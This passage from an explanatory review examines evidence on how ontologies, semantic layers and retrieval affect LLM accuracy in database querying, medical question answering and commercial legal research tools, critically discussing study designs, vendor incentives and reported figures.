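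Sequeda and colleagues found different faults in the failed SQL and SPARQL queries. In SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, filtered on values that the database did not contain, and joined tables wrongly. In SPARQL, it used only terms that existed in the ontology, but it sometimes skipped a step between two of them or reversed a relation. Some failures were small, such as returning the database's internal identifier when a question asked for the claim number that the company uses.

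### Checking and repairing a query

Just as software can reject "potatoes control mancozeb", it can detect a reversed relation in a query. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, turned this into a procedure. Their example is a request for the policies that an agent sold:

1. GPT-4 reads the question and the ontology and writes a SPARQL query. In the example it puts the agent before "soldByAgent" and the policy after it, which would mean that a policy sold an agent.
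2. A program copies the facts that the query looks for and places them beside the ontology.
3. The program applies a set of rules. The ontology allows only a policy before "soldByAgent", and the query has an agent there. An agent is not a kind of policy, so the query breaks a rule.
4. The program fills in a ready-made English sentence that explains the fault.
5. GPT-4 receives the faulty query and the explanation, with an instruction to rewrite the query. It does not see the question or the ontology again.
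6. The program checks the new query. If three repairs fail, the system reports that it does not know. If the query passes, the database runs it.

The program checks queries without using a language model, so the same query always passes or always fails. The rules also cover pairs of relations. In this ontology, a customer makes a claim against a "policy coverage detail", which belongs to a policy. GPT-4 often linked the claim directly to the policy, as most people would, and the program flagged it. Other rules reject relations that aren't in the ontology, and results that show an internal identifier where a person would expect a number or a name.

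The most common fault, at 37% of rule violations, was giving one thing in a query two relations that belong to different kinds of thing. Violations of the rules about internal identifiers made up 30%, and invented relations only 4%.

Allemang and Sequeda ran the procedure on the same 43 questions, again with GPT-4.

| Type of question | Right at first attempt | Right in the end | "Don't know" | Wrong |
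|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, up to four tables | 51.2% | 76.7% | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| Calculations, up to four tables | 69.8% | 75.1% | 6.0% | 18.9% |
| Lists, five or more tables | 17.2% | 76.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Calculations, five or more tables | 28.2% | 60.6% | 8.4% | 31.0% |
| All | 42.9% | 72.6% | 8.0% | 19.4% |

The gain is 30 percentage points when measured from 42.9%, but 18 when measured from the 54.2% that the same kind of prompt scored in 2023. The first column counts only queries that passed the check on the first try, so it probably leaves out some that broke a rule but would still have returned the right data.

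Allemang and Sequeda's figures do not support their claim that "when we get the wrong answer, we know it". The system failed in about 27% of attempts and reported the failure in 8%, so it caught fewer than a third of its failures. The remaining wrong answers came from queries that had passed every check. The rules compare a query with the ontology, not with the user's question, so if a user asked for loss reserves and GPT-4 wrote a correct query for loss payments, the program would approve it.

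The system got about 79% of the questions it answered right. Allemang and Sequeda describe the 10.5% error rate on the simplest questions as acceptable to users, but report no user study.

### Newer models and better-described tables

Newer models write much better SQL than GPT-4. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, put 11 of the insurance questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 20 times each. When the prompt described only the raw tables, both models scored 64.5%. GPT-4 had scored 32.7% on the same 11 questions in 2023.

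Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, whose product includes a "semantic layer", a simpler relative of an ontology. It defines business measures, such as total premium, and the categories by which people break them down, such as agent. The model only chooses a measure and its categories, and ordinary software writes the SQL, so the query is right whenever the model chooses correctly. A question outside the definitions produces an error message. Both models answered eight of the 11 questions perfectly through this layer. They could not answer the other three, which need joins that the layer cannot express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*.

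The strongest objection to the 2023 result is that Sequeda and colleagues compared a raw database with an ontology and mappings they had fitted to it, which added a great deal of human knowledge to one side of the comparison. The next step in Ganz and Perigaud's experiment bears on this objection because they improved the tables instead. They asked a language model to add as few prepared tables as possible so that the semantic layer could cover all 11 questions, and it created three.

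| Model | SQL, raw tables | SQL, three tables added | Semantic layer, three tables added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 84.1% | 100% |

Three extra tables raised the SQL scores by 20 to 26 points without any ontology, closing most of the gap. The tables were made to fit the 11 test questions, so they might not help with other questions.

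Written explanations can help in the same way. Cube, another company that sells a semantic layer, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail business. According to Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the models' SQL accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points when they were given a 4-kilobyte text, about two printed pages, that explained business conventions, how to calculate measures and the main tables. A few paragraphs of English may therefore supply much of the information that an ontology does, but Cube did not compare the text with an ontology.

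Results on the insurance questions suggest that both the model and the supplied context matter, although Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* concludes that a stronger model cannot make up for missing context. Scores on the same raw tables doubled between GPT-4 and the models of early 2026. With the three added tables, SQL accuracy was 68% for GPT-5.2 and 84% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

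Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports the most recent result on these questions, 220 right answers out of 220 from a system by the software company Bodo. He argues that people need not write the missing information by hand. But the 220 answers are 20 attempts at each of 11 questions. If the 11 were a random sample of the questions that users might ask, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy would be about 74% to 100%. The questions are also public, and developers have worked on them for three years.

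Every company in this comparison sells something that its result favours. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob all worked for data.world when they wrote the 2023 paper, in which they advise companies to invest in knowledge graphs, and data.world built the check-and-repair procedure into a product. But they published the tables, ontology, mappings and questions, without which other companies could not have rerun the test with newer models.

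The databases in all these tests are also small enough for a prompt to hold their full descriptions. Ganz and Perigaud, who used 15 tables, note that this would not be practical for much larger databases. A company with the full 199 tables would first have to search for the relevant part of the description, and the search could miss a table just as a retriever can miss a passage.

### Names, comments and formal structure

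An ontology contains readable names, written comments, a list of which relation belongs to which kind of thing, and sometimes logical rules. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, removed these one after another. Their Max Planck research institute has an archive with the records of about 2,000 brain-scanning experiments. Privacy law requires them to process the data on their own computers, so they tested eight Qwen models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

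The researchers wrote an ontology with full English names such as "hasAcquisitionTime" and put it in the prompt in eight forms. The test had 21 questions, such as one about subjects over a certain age in a particular study. The table gives the best score any model reached with each form.

| Form of the ontology in the prompt | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| Without the comments and labels | 81% |
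| Short lists of names, in three versions | 62–71% |
| Raw list of linked facts | 48% |
| Readable names replaced by meaningless ones, in two versions | 5–19% |

Names made the largest difference, because the meaning of a relation can be inferred from "hasHandedness" but not from an arbitrary code. Comments added another 19 points because they included details such as which values a field can take. The complete ontology took about 18,000 tokens and the short lists about 2,000, so there was little reason to save space on a small system.

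Fitch and Kurtz then automatically converted the same ontology into SQL tables, keeping the names and comments. The best SQL score was 57%, against 100% for SPARQL. They attribute the difference to structure lost in the conversion, such as relations that a query can follow in either direction. They acknowledge that tables designed by hand for these questions would probably narrow the gap. They also cite an experiment by Vejvar and Fujimoto in which SQL beat SPARQL when the descriptions were terse.

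The 100% result may not hold for new questions. Fitch and Kurtz developed the ontology, the prompt and the questions together, renaming terms and adding instructions whenever a test failed, and had no separate set of questions to test on. They also report the best of many combinations of model, prompt and settings, which biases every figure in the table upwards.

For simple questions, the names alone may be enough. Rasheed and Aguado (2025), in *LLM-Based Natural Language to SPARQL Translation over Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph*, tested two models on 20 questions about the European Union's register of railway infrastructure. Plain lists of the terms gave results competitive with a shortened version of the ontology. Their published example questions mostly ask for lists, such as all operational points or all national railway lines, and need few links between terms. They did not compare the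 term lists with a complete, commented ontology, which gave the biggest advantage in Fitch and Kurtz's results.

A study of financial contracts also helps separate the effect of the information in a prompt from the effect of its formal structure. In *Constraint-Aware Ontology Engineering for Information Extraction from Financial Contracts*, Kondo, Kundu and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to copy 11 items, including dates, currencies and amounts, from 19 notices of investment transactions. Some prompts described the items in ordinary language and others used an ontology. Some also stated that quantity times unit price gives the gross amount, and that the gross amount plus the fee gives the settlement amount.

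| Description of the items | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 66.2% | 78.9% |
| Ontology | 78.6% | 81.4% |

Two equations in ordinary language raised accuracy as much as an entire ontology did. Nearly all the gain was in the amounts that the equations connect. The rules worked better as informal comments in the ontology (83.8%) than in SHACL, a formal language for data rules (79.6%). Neither approach solved a simpler problem, which was that the model often copied the trade date when a notice gave no settlement date, instead of reporting it missing. Accuracy on that item stayed between 44% and 63%.

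Formal statements are not always worse than informal ones. In *Knowledge Conceptualization Impacts RAG Efficacy*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write queries for two public knowledge graphs, one about geography and natural hazards and the other about people in the historical slave trade. Each graph had a full and an alternative version. The prompt described the graph either as plain links, with two things and the relation between them on each line, or as formal logical statements. The researchers graded 24 queries for each combination of graph, version and description format.

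| Knowledge graph | Correct with plain links | Correct with formal statements |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, full | 9 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Geography, simplified | 20 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Slave trade, original | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Slave trade, alternative | 2 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

Plain links worked better for geography, and formal statements worked better for the slave trade. GPT-4o did much better on the simplified geography graph than on the full one with both descriptions, which suggests that a smaller ontology may help more than a better notation. When a question used words with no counterpart in the description, GPT-4o tended to invent classes and relations, the fault Allemang and Sequeda's program was built to catch. Jaldi and colleagues also found that converting the ontology into the formal notation had lost some of its content, which may have worsened the results for the formal versions.

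### Small models

A hospital or research institute that cannot send its data to an outside company may have to use a model small enough to run on its own computers. Ontologies have helped these models unevenly. In Fitch and Kurtz's experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 100% with an ontology, the 14-billion model 38% and the 8-billion model 24%. The two smallest models did better with SQL, scoring 43% and 38% respectively. The 18,000-token ontology may be too long for them to use well, and their training text probably contains far more SQL than SPARQL.

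In *Ontology-Based Prompt Engineering for Text-to-SPARQL*, Darari tested small models on 30 questions about tuberculosis whose answers were in Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that supports Wikipedia. Wikidata identifies relations by codes, such as P828 for "has cause". Without help, the models answered none of the questions. Darari's system then looked up the code for the disease or person in each question, searched for relations with a similar meaning, and put them into a structured prompt with rules and worked examples. With this prompt, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered between 11 and 13 questions each, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss answered 24.

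The zero is a weak baseline, because a model that has not memorised Wikidata's codes cannot write a working query however well it understands the question. The prompt also combined codes, examples and instructions, and Darari did not test them separately. One worked example asks how a disease is transmitted, and one test question asks in what ways tuberculosis spreads, so some questions may have needed little more than copying. Most of the largest model's failures came from the lookup. When a question asked which event commemorates tuberculosis, the search returned the answer, World Tuberculosis Day, instead of the disease, which the query needed.

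The smallest models can even lose accuracy when they receive an ontology. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues used the Pizza ontology, a teaching example with 100 kinds of thing, such as toppings and bases, and about 800 statements. Six models answered 51 questions without writing queries. The researchers scored each answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer. These scores are not percentages of right answers, and such similarity can be very misleading, as the Ukrainian sentences about the hard disk showed.

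| Model | Parameters | No ontology | Ontology, best format | Ontology, worst format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 39.7 | 34.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.5 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 45.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 46.4 | 55.2 | 39.7 |

The four formats held the same knowledge in different notations, and the choice of format mattered a great deal. With the worst format, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than with no ontology. In the format that suited it best overall, its score on questions that combined several conditions fell from 46.2 to 36.0, while the large Qwen model's score on the same questions rose from 33.9 to 45.4. There were only six such questions, so one or two answers could account for either change.

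## Medicine: when retrieved passages help and when they do harm

The answers to the insurance questions were all in one small database. The answer to a medical question may be in any of millions of articles, textbooks and guidelines, so medical systems commonly use RAG to pick a few passages for the prompt. Most tests of these systems check only the final answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check each step leading to it. Ordinary retrieval usually missed much of the evidence an answer needed, and it lowered the accuracy of the strongest model in the study.

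### Sixteen passages for each question

Half of the 200 test questions came from real patients on an online consultation service. The other half were in the style of the United States medical licensing examination and described a patient, then asked for a diagnosis or the next step. Each question had a list of "must-have statements", the facts an adequate answer has to include. Doctors had already written the lists for the patient questions. GPT-4o extracted the lists for the exam questions from expert explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices. The lists contained 1,924 statements in total, nearly ten per question.

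Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical systems and built a typical one. Its collection held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, and over a million passages from textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches, retrieved the 16 passages closest to each question. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without these passages, producing 800 responses.

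Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers.

| What the experts judged | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Whether each passage supported each must-have statement | 30,784 |
| Whether each reference in an answer came from each of the 16 passages | 26,032 |
| Whether each statement in an answer was correct | 15,970 |
| Whether each answer included each must-have statement | 7,696 |
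| Total | 80,482 |

The residents and fellows did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieved passages, and Kim and colleagues removed the reference lists that might have revealed this.

The search went badly even by a lenient standard, under which a passage was relevant if it partly supported a single must-have statement.

| Result of the search | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
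|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 16 passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements that the passages covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Finding useful passages for exam questions is probably harder because those passages are often about a disease not named in the question. The retriever selects text that resembles the patient description, but the answer may depend on a detail that separates two diagnoses. Supplying more passages raised coverage only slowly and added more irrelevant text.

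### From the passages to the answer

The models received about 3.5 relevant passages per question, of which GPT-4o cited 48.5% and Llama 27.4%. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0% of those that Llama cited. The search found about four of every ten facts that an answer needed. The passages that GPT-4o cited contained about three of those ten, and the passages that Llama cited contained about two.

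In total, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched none of the 16 passages. The researchers searched for a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama. This problem also affects commercial legal research tools.

A response counted as factual only if every statement in it was correct. GPT-4o's share of factual responses fell from 68.0% without retrieved passages to 62.0% with them, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of complete responses, which included every must-have statement in full, fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 points. Because the average response contained about 20 statements, a small rise in errors made many more responses non-factual.

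The drop from 68.0% to 62.0% is 12 responses out of 200, which could be chance. The experts also agreed only moderately on factuality, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But factuality and completeness fell for both models, whether Kim and colleagues counted responses or statements. These results are good evidence that the passages did not help, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

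Two of the answers show how a passage can mislead a model. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body processes the drug. The study had used a 400 mg dose but had not examined which dose was safe. In the other case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its medical answer. Anyone would notice the comic-book mistake, but the ibuprofen claim seems sound and cites a real study, so a reader would have to open the study to discover the problem.

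Llama's statements were correct 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Questions with poor search results may also be harder, which could explain part of the differences.

Passages also led models to leave things out. Among must-have statements that the retrieved passages did not support, Llama covered 39.4% with passages and 46.7% without them. GPT-4o's coverage fell from 58.1% without passages to 56.4% with them. The models, especially Llama, seem to have written about the passages they were given and omitted facts they would otherwise have mentioned. Omissions are hard for a reader to spot because the rest of the answer can be coherent.

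When the model both received and cited the evidence, coverage rose by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Llama. These gains are probably overstated, because a model would not normally cite a passage about a fact it leaves out, so the cases with citations are skewed towards facts that appear in the answer.

### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues then tried two known methods together, one to find more of the needed evidence and one to remove irrelevant passages:

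1. The model answers the question without any passages and writes out its reasoning.
2. This reasoning and answer, without the reference list, replace the question as the search query. If the model suspects a particular disease, the search now includes its name.
3. The retriever returns the 256 closest passages.
4. A filter labels each passage "yes" or "no" according to whether it contains evidence for the question.
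5. The model receives the original question and the highest-ranked passages that passed, up to 32 in the main tests. If none passed, it answers without passages.

The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the team trained on the experts' judgements of 3,200 question-passage pairs. Its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the same model without this training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. The main model needs no retraining, but the method still depends on expert labels and a trained filter.

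Kim and colleagues tested the repairs on questions they had not used to find the faults or train the filter. These included 2,374 questions from five public medical question sets and 1,278 Clinical Challenges, which are multiple-choice cases published by the JAMA group of medical journals. On the question sets, both repairs helped Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary retrieval raised its accuracy by 2.1 points, filtering alone by 3.9, rewriting alone by 4.8, and the two repairs together by 6.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, rewriting alone raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and adding the filter increased that gain only to 2.6.

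When experts checked the repaired system's citations on 27 JAMA cases with Llama-3.1-8B, 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant, down from 51.0% with ordinary retrieval. In six of the 27 cases, none of the top eight passages was relevant, compared with five before the repairs. Rewriting also sends the search in the wrong direction when the model's first guess is wrong. In one case involving a child, the model first suspected parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection. The search then concentrated on that virus and found nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a disease spread by ticks.

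The last test used 2,019 real dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. The models read the notes, without photographs, and listed possible diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B put a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases on its own, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with the repairs. These records are not public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Dermatologists also compared the three versions on 40 of the cases without knowing which was which. The repaired system more often had a suitable diagnosis among its top three, but each version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40.

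### Stronger models gain less

The table gives the average accuracy of nine models on the five public question sets, from the weakest model without passages to the strongest.

| Model | Without passages | Change with ordinary retrieval | Change with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
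| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The repairs improved on ordinary retrieval for every model, but their advantage over using no passages generally shrank as the models' accuracy without passages rose. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, behaved like general-purpose models of similar accuracy.

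The results on the JAMA cases followed the same pattern. The repairs gained 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. Ordinary retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, so it made about a third more mistakes. The repairs brought it back only to 84.4%.

GPT-5.4's losses with ordinary retrieval are too large to be chance. On the question sets, it loses 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9). The loss of 1.0 point that remains after the repairs is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the repaired system may be about as accurate as GPT-5.4 alone, but it needs an extra answer, a search and a filter for every question.

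The most likely explanation is that a strong model has already learned most of what is in textbooks and published articles, so a relevant passage adds little, while an irrelevant one can still distract it. Strong models also have less room to improve, which would explain smaller gains but not losses. Another possible explanation is that the test questions were in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues looked for questions that a model could complete from memory, and removing the few they found did not materially change the results. Their check would probably miss cases that were discussed in the training data but not memorised word for word.

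These results depend on the collection as well as the model. In a separate comparison with the two Llama models, only the full collection improved results for every type of question. Searching only Wikipedia, or only the textbooks, guidelines and reference work, lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases. Kim and colleagues recommend rerunning the no-context baseline whenever the model, retriever, collection or purpose changes. For example, a hospital that tested its system on GPT-4o could not assume the system would help GPT-5.4.

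### New guidelines and local rules

Kim and colleagues point out that doctors most need retrieval for recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patients' records. Their benchmarks represented none of these well, so they do not conclude that strong models can do without retrieval.

Recent guidelines can contain older advice. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed advice from guidelines published after its release, and found that some of the advice had carried over from earlier versions. But models still have gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest commercial model in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), scored about 80% without retrieval on each of two tests of Brazil's official clinical guidelines.

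The best evidence that putting guideline passages in the prompt helps a strong model comes from a German study. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the national guideline for mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. It also flagged invented details and claims that contradicted the reference or established knowledge.

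| Model | Gain in accuracy (points on the 5-point scale) | Answers with false content, without and with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% |

As in Kim and colleagues' results, accuracy ratings rose least for the strongest models, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. False content fell sharply for all five models. GPT-5's accuracy rating hardly changed even though its share of answers with false content dropped from 28% to 4%. This may be because a wrong dose in an otherwise good answer can have little effect on an average rating.

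The search was also much easier than in the Yale-led study, because it covered a single 156-page document that was certain to be on the right subject. It combined embeddings, keywords and a re-ranker, and placed the right passage in the top five for 92% of questions. When Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its answers reached a rating of 4.96 out of 5 and contained no false content.

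The design favours retrieval because the reference answers came from the same guideline as the retrieved passages, so an answer based on another country's equally sound guideline could count as wrong. This is reasonable for a German clinic, which wants the German answer, but it means the fall in false content partly measures agreement with one document. Blinding also failed for the three surgeons who rated the answers. When asked to guess which answers had used the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time. Claude, which also rated the answers, was not told which had used it either, but may have responded to the same clues. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words, against 484 without, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the gains.

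*Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, on choosing the scan that the American College of Radiology recommends for a patient. F1 was 0.879 with retrieval from the college's guidelines and 0.486 without it. As in the German study, a correct answer had to match one organisation's published rules, which a model may have learned only roughly.

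When guidelines change over time, results depend heavily on the search. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice and other options. They connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

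| Model | Search tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

The last column covers questions that asked for the advice of a named earlier year, as a researcher might when reading an old patient record. Models recall superseded advice badly, so they had more to gain from looking it up. On current advice, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points with one set of tools and lost about 3 with the other. In one failure, the system found the correct guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents and the model answered wrongly. The same paper reports only 70.7% for unaided GPT-5 in another comparison, apparently because that one includes versions of each question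 with the options reordered, so the 5.6-point gain also needs some caution.

Even with the right text in the prompt, models do not always apply it in full. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, so no search was needed, and asked for the new recommendation. The test covered 1,709 real changes, such as a new dose or a narrower group of eligible patients. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every important part of the change in only 77.9%. It might, for example, recommend the new drug but omit the condition that limits who should take it.

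GPT-5 graded the responses. Two physicians checked 300 from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and were slightly stricter. They found 144 incomplete, and 61 of these were also clinically wrong. Zeng and colleagues then explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence over the old advice. The share of clinically correct responses rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

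Hospitals set their own antibiotic policies because resistance differs from place to place. In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) gave 45 clinicians in England simulated cases. Fifteen used a chatbot that searches the hospital's guidelines, 15 used the same company's ordinary guideline app, and 15 used a PDF. The groups prescribed correctly in 15, 9 and 7 cases respectively. Most errors with the PDF were wrong doses or durations, often from misreading a complicated flowchart.

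Waldock and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, but Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives about 0.002 against the PDF and 0.017 against the app. The advantage remains statistically significant, though 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 80%. The study compares ways for clinicians to consult a policy. It had no group using the model without retrieval, and without it the model's answers about the hospital's rules could only have been guesses.

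The evidence for a similar system at a São Paulo hospital is weaker. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, connected GPT-4 to the hospital's antibiotic guide and report that it found the right protocol in 83% of cases. The test used ten simulated cases and had no baseline, and the guide covers only a few infections. At that error rate, a doctor would still need to check every answer.

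### Patient records

A patient's record contains facts that no model could know from training, so some of it has to go into the prompt, and the difficulty is choosing which part. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) took 1,500 decisions from the records of 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. Seventeen models answered a multiple-choice question about each decision three times: with only the relevant facts, with that day's records, and with the whole record up to that day, which averaged about 31,000 tokens.

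All 17 models lost accuracy when they had to find the relevant facts themselves, and they did worse as the record got longer. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 79.1% with the relevant facts, 68.7% with the whole record and 67.1% with the day's records. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 77.4% with the relevant facts to 64.9% with the whole record. The whole record contained the facts, so the models were overlooking or misusing what was in their prompts.

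Xiang and colleagues compared several ways of giving the record to three Qwen3.5 models. The results below are averages for the three.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| One search for relevant parts | 58.9% | 4,308 |
| Summary updated every seven days of the record | 57.9% | 61,968 |
| Repeated searches chosen by the model | 64.2% | 35,786 |

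A single search used about a seventh of the text and was almost as accurate as supplying the whole record, so it saves money but does not improve the answers. Repeated searching gained 4.6 points. The model first works out what decision it faces, looks up basic facts about the patient, and then searches again based on what it finds. The gain was largest, at 5.7 points, on questions that combine evidence from different stages of the pregnancy. Even so, the models were wrong in more than a third of cases.

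Other work suggests that a better single search can work better than giving the model the whole record. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, found that combining two kinds of search with re-ranking outperformed full records overall but did worse on questions that require reasoning over time. For example, a doctor who asks whether a patient's kidney function has declined needs a series of results, and a search that returns only the few closest passages can easily miss one.

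Simple lookups are much more dependable. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), GPT-4.1 fetched data from the live record system of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, with near-perfect accuracy on all but two tasks. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients correctly. The researchers also asked each question in a second wording with the same meaning, and for 38 of the questions only one wording produced a right answer.

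## Law: commercial research tools and false citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge sanctioned them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution, because a model that answers from a database of real cases can cite those instead of inventing its own.

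Irrelevant passages misled the medical models. Even a genuine legal passage on the right subject can mislead, because the decision may have been overruled by a higher court or come from a state whose law does not apply.

### "Hallucination-free" citations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell access to enormous collections of cases and statutes and flag cases that are no longer good law. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* describes legal work as particularly well suited to RAG because these databases already exist and publishers can update them often.

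When a RAG system cites a case, software can link the citation to the document in the database, and a made-up case would have no document to link to. In October 2023 LexisNexis launched its assistant Lexis+ AI and advertised its "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

A hallucination is false material that a model presents as fact, but the companies used the word in different ways. The LexisNexis promise covers only whether a link leads to a real document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on segregated schools. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real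 decision by a different judge.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of commercial AI tools for legal research in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools failed.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
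| General legal research | 80 | Questions from bar exams, or about what a court decided |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A question that rests on a mistake about the law |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The Westlaw tool searches cases and statutes and appears to run on GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without any documents.

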